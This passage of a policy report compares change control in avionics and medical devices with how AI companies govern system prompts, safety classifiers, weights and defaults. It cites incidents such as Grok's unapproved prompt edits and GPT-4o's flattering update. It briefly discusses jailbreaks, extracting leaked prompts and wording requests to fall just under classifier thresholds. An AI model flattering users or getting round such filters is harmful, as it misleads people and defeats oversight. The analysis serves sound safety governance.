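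The regulator instead reviews the table's size and permitted range of values, the tests run with a few sample tables, and the developer's plan for checking later ones. The manufacturer then needs an approved process for filling in and verifying each table. But changing data that the developer fills in before certification, such as the list of messages that components exchange, requires an analysis of the effects, new verification and recertification.

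If a program generates a data file and nobody verifies the result, the company must also qualify the program, which means showing that it is reliable enough for this use. Cloudflare had no such safeguard for the database query that wrote its feature file.

Airlines can edit some data themselves, but only if their changes can't adversely affect safety, the aircraft's capabilities, the crew's workload, the rest of the software or the mechanisms that protect it. An option that looks like a customer preference doesn't qualify if a wrong choice could harm any of these.

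### The A400M crash at Seville

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M, a four-engine military transport plane, crashed near Seville during a test flight before delivery, killing four of its six crew. In June, investigators confirmed that three engines had "experienced power frozen after lift-off" and hadn't responded to the crew, according to Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators*.

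Early in the A400M investigation, attention focused on torque calibration parameters, which Airbus workers had accidentally erased on three engines while installing software. These numbers are different for each engine, and the computer that controls an engine can't work without them, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*.

The Reuters article *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) draws on extracts from the Spanish military's confidential final report. The first attempt to install the software failed and wiped data files, which the later upload didn't restore. Nothing warned the pilots before take-off.

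Once the plane was in the air, the three engines without data froze at maximum power, according to Hepher's sources. The crew reduced thrust because air traffic controllers had told them to stay at 1,500 feet. Those engines then locked at idle, and the plane crashed seconds later.

The engine makers had warned Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could cause a loss of engine data, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The investigators found a technical failure rather than the human error the engine makers had in mind, but concluded that the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation risks. They also found that Airbus and the engine makers disagreed about who should have installed the software, partly because the plane was subject to both civil and military rules.

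This accident happened because the calibration files were missing, so checking the values in them would not have prevented it. Somebody needed to check the aircraft after the last step of the installation, and the engine computers needed a safe response to missing data. DO-178C has an objective that the code and its data files are loaded into the target computer. EASA's 2017 guidance also recommends protecting software that technicians load in the field against corruption and partial loading. Similarly, Google's Service Control failed in June 2025 because it had no safe response to blank fields in a policy record.

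### Navigation databases

Aircraft also carry databases of routes, runways, terrain and obstacles, which change much more often than the software that reads them. Regulators treat these databases separately from parameter data items, under DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data.

*Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the agency oversees aeronautical databases. Aircraft had relied on navigation databases since the 1970s, but the agency had no means of overseeing them until 2005. It now reviews a supplier's process and issues a letter of acceptance. If the letter also covers compatibility with a particular navigation system, the supplier can send that system new data without getting approval for each update. Without a letter, an update that could affect safety usually counts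 as a design change, an approach the agency doesn't expect to work well for databases that need updating more than once a year.

The letter comes with conditions:

- The supplier must tell customers and the agency within 72 hours of confirming an error that could affect safety.
- It must audit its whole process at least once a year.
- It must get major changes to the process accepted before using them.
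- Each release must come with a statement of any known departures from the agreed data quality.

The amount of checking depends on the risk from bad data, and data with no effect on safety needs no acceptance. DO-200C, the successor to DO-200B, received approval for publication in June 2024, according to RTCA's *Insights from June Special Committee Meetings on Aviation Standards!* (2024).

This is closer than DO-178C to what a security or AI company does, because the regulator accepts a process that then produces many updates. CrowdStrike's Content Validator also let the company approve new content without full retesting, but no outsider had to accept that process.

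### Settings in medical devices

The main international standard for medical device software is IEC 62304, first published in 2006. Like DO-178C, it classifies software by the harm that a failure could cause. Class A software can't cause injury, Class B could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C could cause death or serious injury.

IEC 62304 mostly uses "configuration" to mean the identified parts and versions that make up a release, not settings. But its definition of a software item includes control data as well as source code, so a settings file that the manufacturer supplies falls under the same change control as the code. Someone has to approve the change, and the manufacturer has to verify it, record it and consider whether it creates a new hazard. The standard has no equivalent of DO-178C's separate objectives for data files.

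IEC 62304 applies to manufacturers, but hospitals choose many of the settings. An infusion pump, for example, uses a drug library, a file of drugs and dose limits that the hospital's pharmacists usually prepare. A wrong limit in this file can allow a dangerous dose even if the pump's code has no faults.

In 2008 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the stored instructions on a CT scanner to get better images of blood flow in the brain, and the change harmed patients. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned that 206 patients over 18 months had received about eight times the expected dose of radiation. Some lost patches of hair, and the hospital found the error after a patient reported hair loss. The scanner produced usable images throughout. In 2010 an American trade association published a standard for scanners that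 warn the operator before a scan if the settings would exceed a chosen dose.

### When a change needs a new submission

Most medium-risk devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change requires a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use.

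The FDA's guidance of October 2017 turns this into a series of questions about software changes. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect, usually doesn't need a new submission. Neither does one that only returns the device to its cleared specification. Otherwise, the manufacturer asks whether the change:

- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control;
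- adds or alters a safeguard against significant harm;
- could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job.

A yes to any of these questions usually means a new submission. The questions concern a change's effects, so a manufacturer must consider them when it lowers a default alarm limit, as it does when it rewrites an algorithm. The weakness is that the manufacturer answers them itself. If it decides that no submission is necessary, it records its reasons and makes the change.

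### Approving model updates in advance

These rules suit machine learning badly because each retraining could affect a model's clinical performance. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make specified future changes without a new submission for each. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

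A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. The device generally has to stay within its intended use.

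Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in head scans of adults. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on scans from new brands of scanner. The company must test each new version on 400 scans with bleeding and 600 without. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 88% for the share of bleeds caught and at least 85% for the share of healthy scans cleared.

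| Update | Bleeds caught | Healthy scans cleared | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with a new scanner brand | 372 of 400 (93%, lower end 90.5%) | 546 of 600 (91%, lower end 88.7%) | Yes |
| Retrained with another scanner brand | 360 of 400 (90%, lower end 87.1%) | 546 of 600 (91%, lower end 88.7%) | No, because it might catch fewer than 88% |
| Extended to children's scans | 380 of 400 (95%, lower end 92.9%) | 558 of 600 (93%, lower end 91.0%) | No, because the plan covers only adults |

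The update for children has the best scores, but the company would still need a new submission, because the FDA never considered the risks of using the device on children.

Plans probably cover only a minority of AI devices. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in December 2024, and the agency had authorised most of them before the 2022 law. The manufacturers of those older devices would have to make a new submission to add a plan.

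### What carries over to chatbots

An AI company could list everything that changes its product's behaviour, as an aircraft maker lists its data files, and give each item its own version number. For a chatbot, the list would include the system prompt, default settings, safety classifiers and their thresholds, the rules that route requests between models, and the weights. DO-178C requires that a data file contain nothing outside its specification. A similar rule would cover faults like the old instructions that reached Grok in July 2025, and checking the live prompt against an approved version could have found the extra lines.

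The company could also match the testing to the possible harm. A change to a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons deserves more testing than a change to an instruction about answer length. This is harder to do for model weights, because the same model may help one customer write poems and another decide whether to call an ambulance. If the weights are tested to the level that their most critical use requires, as an avionics data file normally is, every new model needs the most rigorous testing.

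Approval in advance would suit frequent changes such as classifier updates. Cloudflare's 2019 procedure for firewall rules was similar, but it set no limit on the processing time a rule could use. A change control plan would have needed such a limit and a test for it.

A plan would have been less certain to stop the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The impact assessment would have required OpenAI's staff to list the risks of rewarding answers that users liked, and they might have included flattery. If they had not, the protocol would not have tested for it.

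### Where the comparison breaks down

A medical device has an intended use, so the manufacturer can say which patients it is for and what counts as a correct answer. People use a general chatbot for programming, homework, medical questions and companionship. No test set represents all of these uses, and a change can improve one while harming another. The comparison with medical devices works better for a narrow product, such as an assistant that only answers questions about a bank's accounts.

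DO-178C also relies on elements that engineers can list and check one at a time. A time limit, for example, has a type, a range and a correct value. A system prompt is free text, and a model's weights are billions of numbers with no individual requirements, so nobody can say whether a particular one is correct. A company therefore can't show in advance that a model will handle every valid prompt properly. Under the avionics rules, it would have to test each new prompt with each model that uses it. Anthropic made roughly this commitment in April 2026, when it promised to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt.

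Publishers also issue navigation data only every 28 days, or 13 times a year, while CrowdStrike was releasing about 4,000 content updates a year. Certified software need not be as slow to develop as its reputation suggests. Umer compared two projects at one aerospace company and found that a team working in short cycles spent 76% less effort per requirement and still met the objectives for Level A, although it did more verification work because it repeated the same activities in each cycle. Unlike chatbots, aircraft databases don't face attackers looking for gaps in them. If people find a way past a chatbot's safety classifier, the company may need to change the classifier within hours, which leaves no time for an outside review of that change.

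## Published prompts and change logs

Most chatbot users learn about changes only if the company publishes them. Some AI companies publish their system prompts, some keep logs of updates, and OpenAI publishes a long description of how it wants its models to behave. These records can help outsiders work out whether a strange answer came from a deliberate change, as long as the records match what the company is running.

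### What each company publishes

In August 2024 Anthropic promised to publish the default prompts of its Claude apps, with release notes when it changed them, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. Readers can compare versions line by line. daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* summarises one such comparison, from April 2026. In the newer prompt, Anthropic greatly expanded the instructions on child safety, asked for shorter answers, and told Claude to act more often instead of asking clarifying questions.

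According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models contain only one version of the core prompt, which Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used in other chats. A copy of the page from late October 2026, about a month earlier, lacks this explanation. Anthropic may have started using more versions, or it may have described an old practice more precisely.

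xAI started publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the unapproved edit about South Africa. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies that made their prompts public. The files are on GitHub, and xAI describes them as the prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok account on X.

OpenAI publishes descriptions of its changes rather than the prompts. It keeps one log for models and another for ChatGPT as a product. When it edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but didn't publish the new wording.

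OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and has archived every version since February 2025. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec covers the model but not the whole product, and it usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within three months. To measure how closely its models follow the Spec, OpenAI has another model score each answer from 1 to 7 five times and takes the median.

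Google keeps a changelog for the Gemini API, but The Verge didn't name Google among the companies that publish prompts. Outsiders have extracted copies of the Gemini app's instructions. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, contains what its compilers present as the full instructions for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant.

### What the records leave out

A live prompt usually covers much more than tone. The extracted GPT-5.3 Instant prompt, for example, also covers when to use tools, how to personalise answers and how to display images. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for chats with web search, so an outsider couldn't trace a fault to a badly worded instruction about searching.

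Companies seldom give much detail about their safety filters. In its *ChatGPT release notes* for 3 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had extra monitoring that might pause or stop a conversation if an agent seemed to have misread its instructions. It didn't explain what would set the monitor off, so a user whose conversation stops can't tell whether OpenAI has recently made the monitor stricter.

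Companies also change a model without changing its name. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI gave paying users an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with "more reliable facts" and "more focused answers". It didn't say whether it had trained the model further or edited its instructions. The update appears in the ChatGPT log, but the model log has no entries between 9 July and 18 August.

The logs can also be late or incomplete. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. The model log records the withdrawal but has no entry for the release. OpenAI also took 25 days to correct the thinking-time setting that it had reduced by mistake in January 2026.

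The dates in change logs also need checking. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* copies OpenAI's entries and records when Releasebot first detected each one. One entry is dated 23 November 2026, but Releasebot first detected it on 3 December. The entry announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT's chat menu on 23 December, so users may have had 20 days' notice instead of 30. Releasebot may have detected the entry late, but it detected several others on the day they were dated.

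### Checking Grok's published prompt

After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI quoted the instructions it blamed for them. GitHub keeps past versions of each file, so outsiders could check whether those instructions had ever been in xAI's public prompt repository. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the instruction not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct wasn't in the repository's history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the updates.

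xAI may have retired the old instructions before it began publishing prompts that May, so the missing sentence doesn't show that the company was hiding anything. But during the episode, people who read the repository saw a different prompt from the one Grok was using, and could have blamed the similar line that xAI had just added to the public version.

Automatic updates might not have exposed this fault either. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files as Jinja2 templates, which are text with gaps that a program fills in when it runs. A template might have a gap for today's date and a condition that adds a paragraph for certain users.

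A template might end with a gap for extra instructions that is normally empty. If engineers update the surrounding code and it starts putting three old lines in the gap, the model receives a different prompt even though the published file hasn't changed. Something like this could have happened at xAI, which blamed code that ran before the model received a post. Any check against an approved copy would therefore have to use the finished text, not the template.

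Asking a chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable check. Willison's post began with an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison then added two innocent explanations, that the website might have failed to display parts of the prompt or that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4.

### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

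In August 2026 ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions while chatting with journalist Graham Barlow about the Japanese series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Barlow had written things like "God damn" but nothing stronger. He reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that colleagues had noticed the same thing and that he had quickly found two Reddit threads about it.

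Barlow's main clue was the Model Spec, which OpenAI had revised that week. Under the spec, ChatGPT should avoid swearing by default, but this is a guideline, so the context of a conversation can override it. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

However, the pirate example was already in the February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), so it can't explain a change 18 months later. OpenAI's summary of the August revision lists changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, along with small edits, but nothing on swearing. Publishing a new Spec also doesn't change the live model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow it.

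The 6 August update is a better candidate because it changed the model paying users were talking to. But OpenAI's description doesn't mention tone, and Barlow thought the swearing had started only "in the last few days", about two weeks after the update. OpenAI might have released the update gradually or edited the prompt without announcing it. Or nothing may have changed; nobody had measured how often ChatGPT swore before. Barlow wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had meant to make ChatGPT more willing to swear.

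The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and OpenAI itself both argue that publishing a Spec helps people tell whether a response was intended. But under such a flexible guideline, swearing at someone who has written "God damn" could be either intended or a fault. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from the Spec, which may make changes of tone even harder to judge.

### Legal and purchasing rules

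Rules in the United States and the European Union require some disclosure, but mostly to buyers and officials:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it include the system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing memo, minimum request | The agency buying the model | No |
| US purchasing memo, additional request | The agency buying the model | If the agency asks |
| EU code, transparency chapter | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model | Not clearly |
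| EU code, safety and security chapter | The AI Office | Yes |

The American rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out an executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

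- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and any classifiers or further training that a reseller has added. OMB suggests that public-facing chatbots may need this extra scrutiny, but it doesn't require the agency or the vendor to publish the answers.

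The memo does little about later changes. In a footnote, OMB asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds enhancements, features or components to a model. Rewording an existing prompt might not count as adding any of these.

The neutrality principle also gives vendors a reason to publish their prompts. It forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could argue that a slanted instruction in a published prompt passes this test, although the same instruction in a hidden prompt would fail.

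Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must add the new terms to those contracts only as far as practicable, or before using an option to extend them. The memo also exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and helps companies comply, includes a standard documentation form in its transparency chapter. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories must revise this form after relevant changes, including model updates, and keep old versions for 10 years. The AI Office could therefore get a fuller history of a model than its users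 can.

It's less clear whether an edit to a chatbot's instructions counts as a relevant change. The form covers subjects such as licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The safety and security chapter is more specific about prompts. It covers models that pose systemic risk, including any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to send the AI Office a report that includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

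Companies often use several prompts with one model. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, included an instruction to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, but its API prompt did not. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the code requires a company to supply the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, but not the prompts its customers write. This is Chan's interpretation, not an official one. The prompt a company files with officials when it launches a model also won't reflect later edits unless the company sends an update.

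### Objections to publication

Companies worry that people who can read a chatbot's instructions will find ways around them. Anthropic used a similar argument to defend its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Keeping prompts secret offers only limited protection, because determined outsiders extract them anyway. Chan suggests that the AI Office compare the prompts it receives with extracted ones. According to daily.dev's summary, Anthropic also publishes its instructions for handling people who try to force a yes-or-no answer on a contested topic and then share a screenshot of it, so it evidently thought the openness was worth the risk.

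The case for secrecy is stronger for safety classifiers. Users can't get a classifier's rules by persuading the chatbot to repeat its prompt. If a company published the exact score at which it blocks a request about weapons, attackers could word their requests to score just below it. The company could still publish the date of each classifier update, which would help customers explain a sudden change without showing anyone how to evade the filter.

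Commercial secrecy is another objection. Tech.co described system prompts as the "secret sauce" that many companies guard. Extraction weakens this argument too, but it still applies to the data and reward signals used in training. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes that complex supplier contracts often cover data on people's preferences. Models that score answers during training are also riskier to release than a document like the Spec. The parts that are easiest to publish may therefore not contain the fault. For example, a published prompt would not have revealed the new reward signal behind GPT-4o's sycophancy.

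The last objection is that few people will read the records. The Model Spec grew from about 10 pages to 63 in February 2025, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. OpenAI added entries to the ChatGPT log on 12 days in August 2026, and the GPT-5.6 update appears among items about sticker packs and restaurant reservations.

But a record doesn't need many readers if one of them publicises a fault, as happened with Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump. Software can help by highlighting differences between versions of a prompt. The evidence that outsiders find faults this way is mixed and still comes from individual cases. Willison's search showed that xAI's repository didn't match the live prompt, while Barlow, reading the Model Spec, found a line that had been there for 18 months.

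## Whether prompts, classifiers and weights should be governed as code

Engineers who think non-code updates need more control disagree about what kind. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineering, lists the governance of prompt-based development as an open question. There is little evidence on current practice. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) presents an exploratory survey of only 74 software professionals.

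Four positions recur in what companies and engineers have published, and some companies hold more than one of them.

### One path for every change

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to manage prompts with "the same discipline applied to application code", meaning version control, code review, automated tests, staged deployment and documented rollback. It rates the risk of not doing so as high.

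*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) makes a historical case for treating prompts as code. Early programmers saw their work as translating instructions for a machine, until the software crisis of the late 1960s forced them to recognise that building large, long-lived programs was a different activity. The paper argues that prompts have reached the same point. They now run agents and answer customers, but a company that sees prompt design as a matter of wording will assign it to a clever writer for an afternoon.

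The paper's example is the May 2025 edit that made Grok talk about South Africa. By xAI's account, someone bypassed an existing review process to make it, so the paper oversimplifies when it describes xAI's remedy, published prompts and mandatory review, as "precisely, version control". A version history records the edits that people make through it, but it can't stop an employee who has another way to change the live prompt. To prevent that, the live system has to reject any prompt that didn't come through version control.

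With such a lock, a reviewer could have stopped both unapproved edits to Grok. The lock would not have stopped Claude Code's caching bug, which was in ordinary program code that had already passed review and testing.

The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering is even harder for this position to address, because nobody can review new weights line by line. A reviewer could have read the training plan and asked how rewarding thumbs-up ratings might affect the model. But OpenAI wrote that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually, and that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

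Prompts can follow the same path as code without being released on the same timetable. AWS also recommends releasing prompts separately from application code, and expects teams to reverse a failed prompt in minutes. This is close to what supporters of a separate path want, provided that their path keeps the checks.

### A fast path for urgent changes

The argument for fast updates is that new attacks can appear at any point in a release cycle. For AI companies the main threat is the jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to break its rules. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes safeguard plans from October 2024, which the company describes as non-binding. Under these plans, fast classifiers screen requests and answers in real time, and slower ones check the answers afterwards. When staff learn of a new jailbreak, they quickly retrain the fast classifiers on it, then validate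 and test them. If they can't patch the gap at once, they can adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules.

Cloudflare took a similar view when it kept immediate worldwide release for firewall rules against active attacks.

The outages support this argument less than security companies' use of it would suggest. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was a minor change that wasn't yet meant to block anything. In December 2025 its engineers were responding to an urgent flaw in React, but they released the urgent change gradually, and the outage came from switching off a test tool. CrowdStrike hasn't described its July 2024 rule as an emergency measure, and the company was sending out 10 to 12 updates a day at the time. These fast routes existed because of urgent threats, but at least two of the three changes that failed didn't need them.

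If an outage like CrowdStrike's costs $5.4 billion and happens once in 4,000 updates, immediate release costs customers an average of $1.35 million per update. Releasing in rings, starting with 0.1% of computers, would avoid nearly all of that if an automatic check stopped the release in the first ring, but customers would wait an average of about 87 minutes for each update. By this rough calculation, immediate release is better only when 87 minutes of extra exposure would cost customers more than about $1.35 million. If such outages are ten times rarer, the threshold is $135,000.

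A rule against a flaw that attackers are widely exploiting might pass that test, but a routine rule probably wouldn't. The rate is estimated from a single outage, so these figures could be far too high or too low.

The case for a fast path is better for classifiers. A faulty classifier usually blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through, but it doesn't leave millions of computers needing repair. New versions are also quick to test. Staff can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent requests, on machines that serve no customers. If the old version blocks 3 requests and the new one blocks 300, they know within minutes that something is wrong.

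The stopgap in Anthropic's plan, a system prompt edit, is riskier than the classifier patch because a system prompt affects every answer, while a classifier mostly decides what gets through. Staff also have the least time to test an edit made in an emergency. OpenAI's emergency prompt edit after the GPT-4o update only partly fixed the problem.

### Evaluation as the gate

Others argue that code review is the wrong tool because a prompt's text doesn't show what the model will do with it. *Prompt Edits Aren't Wording Changes* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, compares how a team reviews two 60-line changes. For new access-control code, the team will read the function, trace what depends on it and run the tests. The same team will approve a rewritten system prompt in 30 seconds because the text "reads fine".

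*The Feature Flag You Can't Roll Back Is a Prompt* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends attaching test results to every proposed change. Reviewers then approve or block the change based on pass rates on a fixed set of tasks, scores from model judges and results on cases known to be hard. The article argues that without such tests, review is only a formality.

Staff at AI companies have given similar advice. *LLM prompt evals*, a forum post, quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who called test-driven development (writing the tests first) the "boring yet crucial secret" behind good system prompts. It also quotes Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI, who saw many developers releasing changes without evaluations and "relying on vibes".

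tianpan.co's *Your Prompts Ship Like Cowboys* (2026) adds that companies should automatically send these changes to a small group of reviewers who understand evaluations rather than code. Those reviewers would ask whether a reworded tool description will make the model use the tool more often, for example. They would also ask whether somebody has edited a model judge's prompt without checking again that the judge agrees with people. The second question matters because a careless edit to the judge could let a worse product pass, so the tests need change control too.

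This position describes what went wrong with GPT-4o more accurately than the others, but an evaluation gate wouldn't necessarily have stopped the update. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and Claude Code's length limits passed weeks of testing. Writing the tests first doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of, and a test can't catch an edit that bypasses it, as the edit to Grok's prompt did in May 2025.

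A gate would probably have caught the old instructions that reached Grok that July if xAI had tested the full text the model received.

OpenAI later promised to let testers' impressions block a launch. This still relies on a person's approval, as code review does, but the person approves the model's behavior rather than code.

### Controls that follow the risk

The fourth view is that file types don't matter much, and a company should put its effort where a mistake would do the most harm. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks", under which the scrutiny a model gets should depend on how dangerous it could be.

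OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows why a company might vary its safeguards by model capability. OpenAI had begun monitoring its strongest models more closely during training and testing, and estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It required the monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When it decided that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. Applying the strictest level to every model would have used far more computing power.

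The weakness is that staff have to judge a change's risk before releasing it, and they have often judged it badly. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Cloudflare's engineers used the careful release route for a change that looked dangerous, but sent another by the fast route because it looked harmless. Few people would have expected a change to database permissions to threaten the whole network.

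A company can avoid some of these mistakes by rating the risk of the route a change takes to users instead of the risk of the edit itself. Staff know in advance how many users a change will reach, how quickly they can undo it and whether it touches a safeguard. Cloudflare did something like this when it identified its high-risk configuration pipelines. If a review finds a dangerous type of setting, the team moves it into Snapstone, and every later change to it goes out gradually. Avionics engineers likewise set a data file's assurance level by the worst failure it could cause, however small the edit. By that standard, a one-word change to the prompt of Grok's public X account would have needed strict control.

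### How the four kinds of AI change differ

System prompts are easier to edit than classifiers or weights, since anyone who can write clear instructions can draft one. The few lines of text that differ between two versions are easy to read, but their effect is hard to predict. Undoing an edit takes minutes once somebody knows which line is at fault, but finding that line took four days in Claude Code's case.

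Safety staff change classifiers, possibly whenever a new jailbreak appears. Anybody can compare a new threshold with the old one because each is a single number, but a retrained classifier is a new set of learned numbers, which is harder to compare with the old set. Staff can quickly restore the old classifier, but this reopens any gap the new one closed.

Research teams produce new weights, and they do so far less often than other people edit prompts. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year in ChatGPT. Nobody can tell what changed between two versions by comparing their weights, and when OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, the rollback took about 24 hours.

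A change to a default setting, such as from "high" to "medium", is easy to see, and a company can reverse it almost at once. Anthropic nevertheless took 34 days to reverse Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort, because it was slow to decide that the change had been a mistake.

These differences affect which controls work:

| Control | System prompts | Safety classifiers | Model weights | Default settings |
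|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person approval | Works against unapproved edits; weak at predicting answers | Works for thresholds; weak for learned numbers | Works for the decision to release; useless on the numbers | Works against errors; weak at predicting what users want |
| Type checks | Catch little beyond an empty or overlong prompt | Work for thresholds | Catch a damaged file, not bad behaviour | Work |
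| Behavioural tests | Work for behaviour that somebody thought to test | Work well, because the result is usually block or allow | Work for behaviour that somebody thought to test | Work if staff test the new value |
| Staged rollout | Works if the company measures the right thing | Works well for wrongly blocked requests | Works if the company measures the right thing | Works, but can take weeks to show a small loss |
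| Monitoring | Catches shocking answers; slow for small declines | Catches wrongly blocked requests; often misses harmful ones | Catches obvious changes; slow for small ones | Catches complaints, if staff can tell them from the usual ones |
| Disclosure | Works, if the published text is the live text | Works for dates; risky for thresholds | Works for dates and aims | Works |

Type checks, such as confirming that a time limit is a number, are among the easiest safeguards to apply to ordinary settings. They do very little for prompts and weights. No such rule, for example, separates a good instruction from a bad one.

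A classifier's missed detections are harder to notice than its wrongful blocks, because customers complain when they are wrongly blocked, while someone who gets weapons advice has no reason to report it. Anthropic's second, slower layer of classifiers is meant to find these missed cases.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Companies' safety frameworks and the EU's code also specify when a changed model needs to be reassessed, but they mainly address severe harm. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from one incident.

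Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the EU code, which requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before releasing one of their most advanced models. They must reassess the model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for calling its risks acceptable "has been materially undermined", for example by a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to. Such a change might come from more training, new tools or more computing power for the model's answers. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a process to run before "a significant update" of an existing model.

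New weights can therefore count. So can a default setting that lets a model reason for longer, because the model then uses more computing power to answer. The examples don't include system prompts or classifiers. But the code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among its safety measures, so loosening a classifier would count if the company's case that the risks are acceptable had relied on it. A new prompt would count if it changed the model's tendencies enough to undermine that case. The tendencies listed in the code include discriminatory bias and producing misinformation. This is the most natural reading, but the code doesn't settle the matter, and the company makes the first judgement about what is material.

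Tightening a classifier against a new jailbreak would not normally undermine the company's case, so the code allows the company to make such a change quickly. Under the code, the company should also run lighter evaluations at trigger points it defines. It could run them for every prompt change, but the code doesn't require this.

The code requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only material changes to capabilities. An update that makes a model flatter its users changes its propensities, or tendencies, but may not change its capabilities. OpenAI's document is a public summary, though, so the company's full framework may follow the code more closely.

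OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also bases its requirements on a model's capabilities. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It also promises to track noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in a report, such as classifiers, and to disclose them, generally in the next report. Anthropic might therefore loosen a classifier without first publishing a new assessment, and report the change afterwards. It does say it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

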